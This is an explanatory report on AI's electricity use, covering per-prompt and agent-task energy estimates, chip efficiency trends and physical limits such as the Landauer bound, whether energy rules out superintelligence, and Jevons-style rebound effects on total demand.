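The median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, according to power readings from the Google machines that served users. Elsworth and colleagues added up the energy used by every model behind the service, including idle machines and cooling, and divided it by the number of prompts. They left out training, users' devices and the internet connections to those devices. When they counted only the accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, the figure was 0.10 Wh. Most earlier measurements of AI models had a similarly narrow scope.

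Other estimates for a simple query are similar. *TokWatt* gives 0.34 Wh as the middle value for a short chat answer. Five of its estimates, for the default models of ChatGPT and Gemini or for similar services, differ by at most a factor of 1.8. An estimate from 2023 was about ten times as high, but it relied on early guesses about hardware and use, so the difference doesn't show that energy per reply fell tenfold. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues argue in *Energy Use of AI Inference* that public estimates tend to be too high because they ignore the efficiency of large services. A busy service can handle many requests together and read the model from memory once for all of them.

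According to Google's study, the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Improvements to the models accounted for a factor of 23 and keeping machines busier for a factor of 1.4, which together explain almost the whole fall. Google's engineers used models that activate only a small part of their network for each prompt, less precise numbers, and small models trained to imitate larger ones.

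Median energy per prompt can fall much faster than total energy use. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Gemini's models by average energy per prompt, then reported the average for the model that served the median prompt. Suppose that 55% of prompts go to a model that uses 5 Wh per prompt and 45% to one that uses 0.2 Wh. The median is then 5 Wh. If a tenth of all prompts move to the smaller model, the median drops to 0.2 Wh, a 25-fold fall, while total energy use drops by 17%.

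Google chose the median because a few very heavy prompts distort the mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user but a poor guide to Google's electricity demand, and the study doesn't give the mean. A 33-fold fall implies that the median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024, more than twice the high estimate from 2023. Google's starting point was probably unusually high, so other companies are unlikely to have matched the fall.

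Outside critics, including the water researcher Shaolei Ren, objected mostly to the study's water and carbon figures, and their objections to these don't affect the energy figure of 0.24 Wh. The water figure leaves out the water that power stations use, and the carbon figure gives Google credit for clean electricity it buys. Without that credit, the emissions counted for each kilowatt-hour in 2024 would have been 3.7 times as high.

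Falling prices also suggest rapid progress. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they can fall faster than energy use. If energy per task falls tenfold a year and chips contribute a factor of 1.4, other improvements must contribute a factor of about seven.

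Chatbot replies account for very little of AI's electricity use. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* repeats an IEA calculation that assumes 10 billion chatbot queries a day worldwide, each using a generous 1 Wh. That adds up to 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Companies don't disclose where the rest goes. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI that people use without asking for it, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation.

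### Agents and the mix of tasks

*TokWatt*'s middle values show how much the energy depends on the kind of task:

| One use of AI | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Answer with step-by-step reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
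| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

The figures for agents are the least certain. No company has published a measurement, and these figures come from the usage logs of two people, who multiplied the amount of text their agents processed by estimates of the energy needed to process it.

The IEA estimates, as reported by Our World in Data, that a standard request to an agent uses about 1.1 Wh and one that also uses reasoning about 50 Wh. Ritchie notes that these estimates include only the GPUs, so the full energy could be up to twice as high. The 0.24 Wh for a Gemini prompt already includes everything in the data centre. A fairer comparison is therefore 0.3 Wh against as much as 100 Wh, a ratio of more than 300. However, according to Elsworth and colleagues, the benchmark behind the IEA's estimates handles one request at a time, which probably uses more energy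 per request than a busy service would.

Agents use so much energy because they read far more than they write. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined eight leading models on software repairs and found that these repairs used orders of magnitude more tokens (the words or pieces of words that models process) than chat or reasoning tasks. Most of the cost came from input, even though the systems cached earlier text to avoid processing it from scratch.

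Suppose an agent takes 50 steps. At each step it reads 1,500 new tokens, such as the contents of a file, writes 500 tokens, and rereads all the earlier tokens from the cache. One analysis in *TokWatt* estimates 1,950 Wh per million tokens written, 390 Wh per million new tokens read and 39 Wh per million reread. The agent would use 49 Wh to write, 29 Wh to read new text and 96 Wh to reread old text, or 174 Wh in all. A job of 100 steps would use about 540 Wh, because rereading roughly quadruples when the number of steps doubles.

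*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared a direct request to a model with systems of one, two and four agents on five kinds of software task, including writing code and finding security flaws. Average energy use generally rose as the systems became more complex.

A small shift towards agents can cancel a year's gain in efficiency. If a share *a* of requests goes to agents and the rest are simple queries, the average energy per request is:

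average energy = (1 − *a*) × 0.3 Wh + *a* × 100 Wh

Suppose nobody uses agents at first, so the average request takes 0.3 Wh. A year later, the energy needed has fallen tenfold, to 0.03 Wh for an ordinary request and 10 Wh for an agent's task. The average is back at 0.3 Wh if 2.7% of requests now go to agents. After a second tenfold fall, 30% would have to go to agents to keep the average at 0.3 Wh. After a third, an agent's task would need only 0.1 Wh, so the average would be below 0.3 Wh even if every request went to an agent. The shift to agents can therefore offset efficiency gains this rapid for a couple of years. To offset them for longer, tasks would have to keep needing more computation.

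Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. These researchers are not typical users, but their use shows how quickly demand can grow among people who have easy access to agents and work that agents can do well. *TokWatt* calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day, the agents would need about 63 GW of power on average, close to the forecast average for all the world's data centres in 2026.

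Energy per request also makes agents look less efficient than they are, since an agent may do in one request what would take a person dozens of chatbot queries. Energy per finished job would be a better measure, but it has to include the energy used in failed attempts. An agent that uses 100 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time needs 200 Wh per finished job on average.

### Chips that suit agents better

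AI chips' capacity to run agents has grown faster than their raw computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6 times. Epoch AI combined chip sales with an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, as its *AI chips* explains.

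A model keeps intermediate results for every token in a conversation. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that long conversations can fill an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory. Operators then have to move some of these results to slower memory and bring them back efficiently. An accelerator with more memory can serve more agents even if it does no more arithmetic per second, so part of the gain for agents comes from using more of the memory that phone and computer makers can't get.

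Ostrovsky estimates that the data centres' power needs roughly doubled over a year. If that applies to the same chips, the number of agents each watt could support rose about 2.3 times, while computation per watt rose only 1.3 times. If the 2.3-fold gain were repeated every year, hardware improvements alone would take about seven years to cut the energy for a task from 100 Wh to 0.3 Wh. This calculation is rough because Epoch AI estimated what the chips could do, not how much energy they used.

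Direct measurements of efficiency are starting to appear. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt of measured power while still responding quickly enough. Repeating it on each new generation of chips would show the efficiency trend much better than comparing specifications.

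### Smaller transistors, smaller models and smaller machines

Smaller transistors still save energy, though less than they did before 2005. Designers have used the saving to put more computation on each accelerator instead of lowering its power use. The maximum power of Nvidia's main AI chip rose from 400 watts in 2020 to 700 watts in the H100 and 1,000 watts in the B200.

Smaller models save much more. The lowest estimate in *TokWatt* for a short chat answer is 0.032 Wh, about a tenth of the middle value, for a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers set during training). A specialised model that only sorts text into categories needs about 0.002 Wh. Many everyday jobs don't need a large general model, and in *Is a compute crunch coming?* Epoch AI expects small models to match today's best models soon. However, Ostrovsky notes that companies have so far more than used up such savings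 by building larger models, which attract more customers.

Some small models can run on a phone or laptop, which moves their electricity use out of the data centre. *AgentStop* (2026) measured agents on consumer devices and found that a failed coding task used about 3 Wh, compared with 0.35 Wh for a failed question that required a web search. Three watt-hours is about 5% of a typical laptop battery and far less than the 150 Wh estimated for a coding agent in a data centre. But a failed coding task could take 8 to 10 minutes and 50 to 60 calls to the model.

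A small model that fails often can use more energy per finished job than a larger one. In a hypothetical example, a small model that uses 3 Wh per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time needs 15 Wh per finished job, while a larger model that uses 10 Wh per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time needs 12.5 Wh. *AgentStop* tries to reduce this waste by predicting which attempts will fail and ending them early.

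Running models on people's own devices also requires more memory in those devices. The coding model in *AgentStop* uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation, but the device still has to store all of them. Even at 4 bits each, they take up 15 gigabytes, which is more memory than most phones have. Local AI could therefore ease the competition for electricity near data centres but worsen the memory shortage for people who buy cheap phones.

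Smaller machines don't necessarily use less electricity. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers, meaning the power they draw for their size, rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and expects a further fourfold increase by 2027. If efficiency improved by 40% a year from 2020 to 2025, servers of the same size would have done about 60 times as much computation in 2025 as in 2020, using 11 times the power. A rack of AI servers gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers and can weigh more than a pickup truck.

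Packing chips closely saves some energy by shortening the connections between them, and it lets an operator fit more computing on the same land. Nearby homes may benefit if the data centre needs less land, but they still share a grid with it. If the operator fills the saved space with more racks, the building needs a larger grid connection.

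## Physical theory: how much more efficient computers could become

Chips can't keep becoming 40% more efficient every year, because a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. Today's chips release far more than that minimum, but the current type of chip will probably stop improving long before reaching it, at perhaps 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100.

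### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must release to erase one bit. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), so the reset lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, according to the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that means releasing heat of at least:

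kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cooling the computer lowers this minimum, but a refrigerator then has to pump the heat out to the warmer surroundings, which takes at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times the limit for erasing one bit. Chips can't improve by nearly that much, because each operation erases many bits. A processor multiplies numbers using simple circuits called logic gates, most of which discard information. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 doesn't show which of the other three combinations went in.

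A transistor also needs more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, because random thermal motion would often flip one that worked close to the limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that a practical switch needs at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. They also estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, and that typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at once. A tenth of 4,800 is 480 switches, which take 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at the lowest switching energy. The H100 uses about 50,000 times that much, a far smaller gap than 250 million.

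Moving data takes energy too. The arithmetic in a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while moving a single bit across a chip uses 0.6 and reading one from DRAM uses about 5. Reading a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 100 times the total energy an H100 uses per operation. A chip can be efficient only if it uses each number many times after reading it.

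### The limits of today's chips

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor). Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × wire length × capacitance per unit length × voltage²)

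They chose a range for each quantity in a chip designed for the greatest possible efficiency at 4-bit arithmetic:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Transistor switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Capacitance (picofarads per centimetre) | 0.2 | 2 |
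| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Drawing random values from these ranges many times and calculating the result for each draw gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as much circuitry as a 4-bit one, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

One standard deviation is a factor of about five in either direction, so the remaining gain could easily be as small as 40-fold or as large as 1,000-fold. The ranges are also partly judgement. Wire energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut it 49-fold, but some engineers doubt that practical chips can work below 0.5 volts. In an industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistors is projected to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by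 2037. Much of the 200-fold gain therefore depends on engineers doing better than the industry expects.

If efficiency kept improving at the 40% a year that Epoch AI measured, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years (1.4^16 ≈ 218). Counting from the H100's announcement in 2022, chips would reach the limit around 2038. The range of 40-fold to 1,000-fold gives 11 to 21 years. Progress would probably slow as chips approached the limit.

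Comparing 4-bit operations directly gives a later date. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip has an implied efficiency of 15 to 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a gain of 250 to 310 times, or another 16 to 17 years of improvement. The dates differ because real chips have saved much less energy by switching to 4-bit numbers than the 16-fold saving that Ho and colleagues assume.

Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of what the chip sold for in 2023. If chips kept getting cheaper after their efficiency stopped improving, electricity would make up more of the cost of computing, and a rise in its price would discourage AI use more than it would today.

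### Reversible, analogue and brain-inspired computers

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy. Landauer dismissed this idea because records of every step would soon fill the memory. In 1973, his IBM colleague Charles Bennett proposed running a calculation forward, storing the answer and then running the calculation backward, which clears the records by undoing each step (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

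Reversible chips also avoid some of the heat that comes from charging wires. An ordinary chip charges a wire and then loses the energy as heat. A reversible chip charges and discharges its wires gradually and recovers some of the energy for the next step using a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth.

Vaire, a British start-up, tested such a chip in August 2025. It used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Ordinary chips achieve about the same saving with one year of improvement. The chip ran at 500 MHz, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which is less than a third of the H100's clock speed. Vaire told eeNews Europe in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* that the chip's logic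 consisted of simple circuits such as adders. The test shows that energy recovery works, but an AI accelerator would be far more complex.

Reversible computing also needs more hardware. Vaire's Hannah Earley told FirstPrinciples that running a chip at half speed cuts its energy use to a quarter. Two slow chips can therefore do the work of one fast chip with half the power. A data centre built this way would use less electricity but need twice as many chips, at a time when chip factories can't meet demand.

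Few engineers have worked on the problem. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who later joined Vaire, estimated that funders had spent tens of millions of dollars on reversible computing over several decades, compared with trillions on conventional computing.

Analogue chips avoid much of the data movement by storing a model's numbers as electrical conductances inside the memory. Applying a voltage to a memory cell produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, so the cell does the multiplication, and currents that meet on a wire add up. The results are noisy, though, and converting them back to digital form takes energy. In 2023 Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM reported a chip with 35 million of these cells that did up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's B200 does about 9 trillion at 4 bits, so the analogue chip's advantage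 would be small even if the two kinds of operation were equally precise.

Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips save energy because their artificial neurons send brief pulses and are otherwise mostly idle. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes simulating a fruit fly's brain wiring on Intel's neuromorphic hardware. Neuromorphic design helps most when few neurons are active. In 2018 James Knight and Thomas Nowotny found that ordinary GPUs simulated a densely connected piece of cortex faster and with less energy than the neuromorphic machines of the time.

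### Comparison with the human brain

The human brain uses about 20 watts. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) attributes the brain's efficiency to sparse activity, short connections in three dimensions and a tolerance for noise. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, calculates that the brain has enough energy for at most 1% of its neurons to fire at once.

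Whether the brain is more efficient than a chip depends on how much computation the brain does, which nobody knows. Joe Carlsmith concluded in work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities. One H100 can do that many using 700 watts, 35 times the brain's power. A chip at the efficiency limit estimated by Ho and colleagues would need about 3.4 watts. But Sandberg cites a median estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would require 700 kilowatts with H100s, or about 3.4 kilowatts with chips at the limit.

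The Landauer limit rules out only the highest estimates of the brain's computation. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. (Sandberg's figure is about twice as high because he used too low a value for the limit.) In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, expects the brain's actual computation to be far below such a maximum, because a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit.

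Jacob Cannell disagrees in *Brain Efficiency*, arguing that the brain is already near the practical limits. If he is right, hardware that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room left to improve. He argues that erasing a bit reliably takes many times kT ln 2 of energy, and that communication uses most of the energy anyway. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes that reliability requires this extra energy, which it puts at a factor of about 50 in Cannell's argument. The switching energies that Ho and colleagues use suggest that such a factor is realistic for transistors, but this doesn't show that every possible device needs it. Better algorithms could also save energy by reducing the number of operations.

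### Does energy use rule out superintelligence?

Some researchers argue that AI far more capable than people would need more energy than civilisation has. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, calculate its power demand as:

power = power of one brain × efficiency gap × number of people × superiority

One estimate is based on a brain that uses 12 watts and the assumption that computers need 27 trillion times as much energy as brains for the same computation. It also assumes that a superintelligence would have to outdo all eight billion people together by a factor of three, chosen because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The superintelligence would then need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. Outdoing one person by the same factor would take 970 terawatts (TW), roughly 800 times the generating capacity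 of the United States.

Stiefel and Coggan base their efficiency gap on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons for one second took a supercomputer more than eight hours at 270 kilowatts. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would draw 2.7 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan then multiply the gap by 30,000 to account for how slowly the simulation ran. Their figures give a gap of about 6.5 trillion, a quarter of the one they published.

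That error hardly affects the argument, which depends much more on whether AI has to do as much computation as a detailed brain simulation. Stiefel and Coggan say it must. They compare it to pulling a cart a given distance, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But physics sets the least work needed to pull a cart, and there is no equivalent minimum number of operations for solving a problem. Sandberg points out that a computer can sort a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. Simulating that person's neurons to sort the list would take far more computation than sorting it directly.

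Brain simulations vary enormously in how much hardware and power they need. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, as many as in a human brain, on about four fifths of China's LineShine supercomputer. TOP500 lists the whole machine at 42 megawatts, so that share would draw about 34 megawatts, or 1/80 of Stiefel and Coggan's 2.7 gigawatts. A simulation of the whole mouse cortex had only nine million neurons but took up most of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, because it modelled each neuron in much more detail.

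CerebroSim doesn't settle the dispute. Its neurons are the simplified kind that Stiefel and Coggan think can't produce intelligence, and its synapses don't learn. Feng and colleagues also don't report how much brain time they simulated, so nobody can calculate the energy per simulated second. Today's AI systems are better evidence because they do useful work without simulating a brain. *TokWatt* estimates that a coding agent's task takes 150 Wh, about what a brain uses in seven and a half hours. Stiefel and Coggan don't count success in limited domains as human-level intelligence, but the agent does work that would take a person time and thought.

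Hardware efficiency isn't fixed either. According to Stiefel and Coggan's own figures, Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, was about 15 times as efficient as the Blue Brain machine. This table shows how much each assumption matters, counting only the power of the accelerators in the last two rows:

| Assumption | Three times one brain | Three times eight billion brains |
|---|---|---|
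| Detailed simulation, as published | 970 TW | 7.8 trillion TW |
| Detailed simulation, with the gap corrected | 230 TW | 1.9 trillion TW |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, on H100s | 2.1 kW | 17 TW |
| The same, on chips 200 times as efficient | 11 W | 0.086 TW |

If AI needed detailed simulation, the one-brain case would still take more than 1 TW with chips 200 times as efficient, which is about the generating capacity of the United States. With Carlsmith's estimate, an AI on the same chips could outdo everyone alive with less power than today's 120 GW (0.12 TW) of data centres. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, the last two rows would be 1,000 times higher, so outdoing everyone would still be out of reach. But an AI wouldn't need to replace eight billion brains to be superintelligent, because much of what those brains do is duplicated or is for seeing and moving. Stiefel and Coggan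 acknowledge that a group's abilities don't grow in proportion to its size, yet their equation multiplies by the full population.

Energy therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence, although it could limit how many such systems run at once.

### What a limit on efficiency means for competition

A physical limit sets the least energy each operation can use but does not determine how many operations people or AI systems will run. If the number of operations grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's computing power has recently done, it would rise 200-fold in less than four years, while chips would take about 16 years to become 200 times as efficient. AI would therefore need more and more electricity long before its chips reached the limit. Once they reached it, every doubling of operations would double the chips' energy use, unless reversible or analogue computers had replaced them.

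## Rebound studies: whether efficiency lowers total energy use

More efficient computers lower AI's total energy use only if people don't respond by running much more computation. Economists call the energy used by this extra computation rebound, and measure it as a share of the saving that engineers would expect if the amount of computation stayed the same. A rebound of 100% cancels the saving, and a larger one, called backfire, raises total energy use. AI's energy use has grown while its efficiency has improved, but this alone doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth.

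### Jevons on coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal use. Many people expected them to make the coal last longer, which he called "wholly a confusion of ideas". If a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, he argued, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they needed per ton to less than a third of the earlier amount, and their total coal use then rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than 30-fold.

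Jevons also described machines that had no market until they became efficient. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, and therefore "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Over the following century, engineers made steam engines ten to fifteen times as efficient, and mines, factories and waterworks adopted them.

He made an exception for household fires, which burned about a third of the coal. He thought most of the coal saved at home would stay saved, because an already warm household has little use for more heat, whereas demand for iron seemed to have no such limit.

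The Scottish figures don't prove that efficiency caused the increase, because railway building would have raised the demand for iron anyway. Economists still disagree about how general the effect is. According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), Khazzoom and Brookes revived the argument from 1980 onwards and agreed with Jevons that backfire is inevitable, while others deny that it happens.

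### When efficiency raises energy use

Suppose computers become ε times as efficient, so the energy cost of each computation falls to 1/ε of what it was. Let η be the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when that cost falls by 1%. The number of computations then rises by a factor of ε^η, and total energy use changes by a factor of:

ε^η × 1/ε = ε^(η−1)

When efficiency improves, total energy use rises only if η is greater than 1. If efficiency doubles, for example, total energy use falls to 71% of its original level when η is 0.5, stays the same when η is 1 and rises to 141% when η is 1.5.

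But customers respond to the whole price of computing, and electricity is only about a tenth of that price for a chip like the H100. In that case, η is about a tenth of the price elasticity.

This table compares three cases with the situation before the improvement. The first two assume a price elasticity of 2.

| Case | Price per task | Number of tasks | Energy per task | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
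| Chips use half the energy, and energy is 10% of the cost | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Better software halves every cost | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Efficiency doubles at a site that has filled its grid connection | Set by demand | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Halving the chips' energy use lowers the price by only 5%, so customers run 11% more tasks and total energy use falls to about 55% of its earlier level. The price elasticity of demand would have to be about 13.5 to cancel the saving. Better software lowers the price much more because it saves time on the chips as well as electricity. A company that already uses all the power its grid connection can supply, and still has customers waiting, will use all of it again after any efficiency improvement.

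New chips usually reduce hardware costs as well as energy use. At the chip prices Epoch AI lists, the H100 costs a third less per unit of computation than its predecessor, the A100, and it uses 45% less energy for the same computation. The combined cost of the chip and five years of electricity at 10 cents per kWh is 36% lower per unit of computation. With a price elasticity of demand of 2, this drop in cost would raise total energy use by a third, despite the more efficient chip. With an elasticity of 1.1, total energy use would fall by 10%, and at about 1.35 it would stay the same.

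The full grid connection is the closest of these cases to AI's position today, although the scarce input is often chips instead of power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's update of its 2024 study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) report that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, limits the market. Power use rises with die size, so they can forecast it from the silicon supply without knowing how much computation the chips will do. As long as companies use every chip they can get, better efficiency mostly gives them more output.

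Efficiency also makes each megawatt more valuable to an AI company when supply is this short. If a site does twice as many tasks with the same power and customers still pay the same for each, its revenue per megawatt doubles. The company can then pay more for a grid connection that a factory or housing developer also wants.

But energy use can still vary within the limits on supply. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres draw on average about half of the power their grid connections allow, because they keep spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. They also assume that servers running finished models will average only 20% of their maximum computing rate in 2030. If that rate were 30% and idle machines drew more power than assumed, the same equipment in the country's data centres would use 782 TWh that year instead of 649 TWh.

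### Why energy use stayed flat in the 2010s

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that efficiency had offset most of the growth in demand in data centres. Writing for Google, Hölzle (2020) reports in *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever* that computing in the world's data centres grew by about 550% between 2010 and 2018. Electricity use rose by only 6%, to 205 TWh, according to Data Center Knowledge. These figures imply that computing grew by 26% a year and efficiency by 25%.

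According to AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020), the researchers measured computing by counting "compute instances", an indicator of how many applications the servers were running. This measure is rough because an instance in 2018 may have done more work than one in 2010.

The figures also can't show how large the rebound was. If better efficiency caused all the growth in computing, η was about 1.03, and the rebound was slightly larger than the saving. If people would have wanted more online video and cloud software anyway, η was much lower, and efficiency prevented a large increase in energy use.

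Some of the savings could be made only once. Slides from the Environmental Law Institute (ELI) attribute a similar plateau in the United States from 2008 to 2014 to the move to very large sites, better cooling, lower power use by idle servers and virtualisation, which lets one server do the work of several. Suppose a server draws 100 watts when idle and 200 watts at full load. Five servers at 10% load draw 550 watts, while one server at 50% load does the same work with 150 watts, a saving of 73%. Combining two servers at 50% load into one at 100% would save only a third, and the server would have no room for sudden demand.

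American data centres' electricity use then tripled, from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023, according to Berkeley Lab (2025). The lab attributes the growth after 2017 largely to AI servers. Smith and colleagues have since revised the recent figures down slightly and estimate 192 TWh for 2024. The number of servers rose from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, including 4.2 million with AI accelerators.

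Efficiency was still improving during this period. ELI's slides show that companies kept moving to large sites and that overhead for cooling and power delivery kept falling. But ordinary servers drew more power, and the remaining savings were too small to offset the growth in equipment.

### Growth in computing compared with efficiency

AI chips are improving in efficiency faster than data centres did in the 2010s, but the amount of computing is growing even faster. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. That is growth of 150% a year, compared with 26% a year for computing during the plateau. Chips become about 1.4 times as efficient each year, so the power needed by new chips multiplies by about 1.8 each year (2.5 ÷ 1.4).

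The figure of 1.8 measures growth in new equipment, whereas the IEA's 50% for 2025 measures growth in the electricity used by whole AI-focused data centres, including equipment from earlier years. If a group of sites draws 100 MW and companies add another 50 MW, the total grows by 50%. If they add 1.8 times as much the next year, they add 90 MW to 150 MW, and the total grows by 60%. If additions kept growing at the same rate, growth in the total would gradually approach 80% a year.

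This explains only part of the difference. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025, which implies that the power capacity of AI chips roughly doubled. The IEA's growth rate seems to be lower mostly because its 2024 figure is higher. If AI chips' power capacity also doubled in 2024, from 7.5 to 15 GW, and average use was 60–80%, they used 57 to 76 TWh that year. The IEA's figures imply 103 TWh for AI-focused sites, perhaps because those sites also run other equipment. For 2025 the two methods give similar results. Electricity use can also lag behind chip sales, because new chips need a building and a grid connection before they can run.

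Growth in chip sales has slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth would have to slow to 1.4 times a year before the power needed by each year's new chips stopped increasing. Even then, total electricity use would rise until companies retired as much capacity as they added.

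### How strongly demand responds to price

If the supply of chips and power caught up with demand, the effect of cheaper AI would depend more on how customers respond to prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied requests sent through Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. They estimate short-run price elasticities "just above one" and conclude that the scope for a Jevons effect is limited. At an elasticity of 1.1, software that halved every cost would raise total energy use by 7%. Chips that halved only electricity use per request would still cut the total by almost half.

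Lisk (2026) finds an average elasticity of about 0.78 for groups of similar models from the same provider. Assuming a quarter fewer potential customers raises the elasticity to about 1.10, above the threshold of 1. These estimates also include customers who switch between products, so demand for AI as a whole is probably less responsive to price.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, since businesses will pay high prices for important work. But it finds some evidence of a Jevons effect for very cheap and fast models, which people use for many more tasks. These models may also have become popular for other reasons, such as quality.

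Small differences in elasticity have large effects because prices have fallen so far. In the 2026 version of their study, Demirer and colleagues report that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. If a constant elasticity applied to the whole price drop, use would rise about 220-fold at an elasticity of 0.78, 2,000-fold at 1.1 and 32,000-fold at 1.5. If energy per task fell as much as the price, total energy use would fall by 78%, double or rise 32-fold, respectively. A short-run estimate is a poor guide to such a large change because companies need time to build products around cheap AI. A use can also be missing from the data until its cost falls far enough, as with Savery's engine.

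Customers also respond to lower prices by choosing better models. According to a summary of a talk by Fradkin from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), the average price customers paid stayed fairly flat while the price of a given level of intelligence fell. A developer who can buy last year's model for much less may buy this year's model instead. If the new model uses as much energy per request as the old one once did, the energy saving disappears even if the number of requests stays the same.

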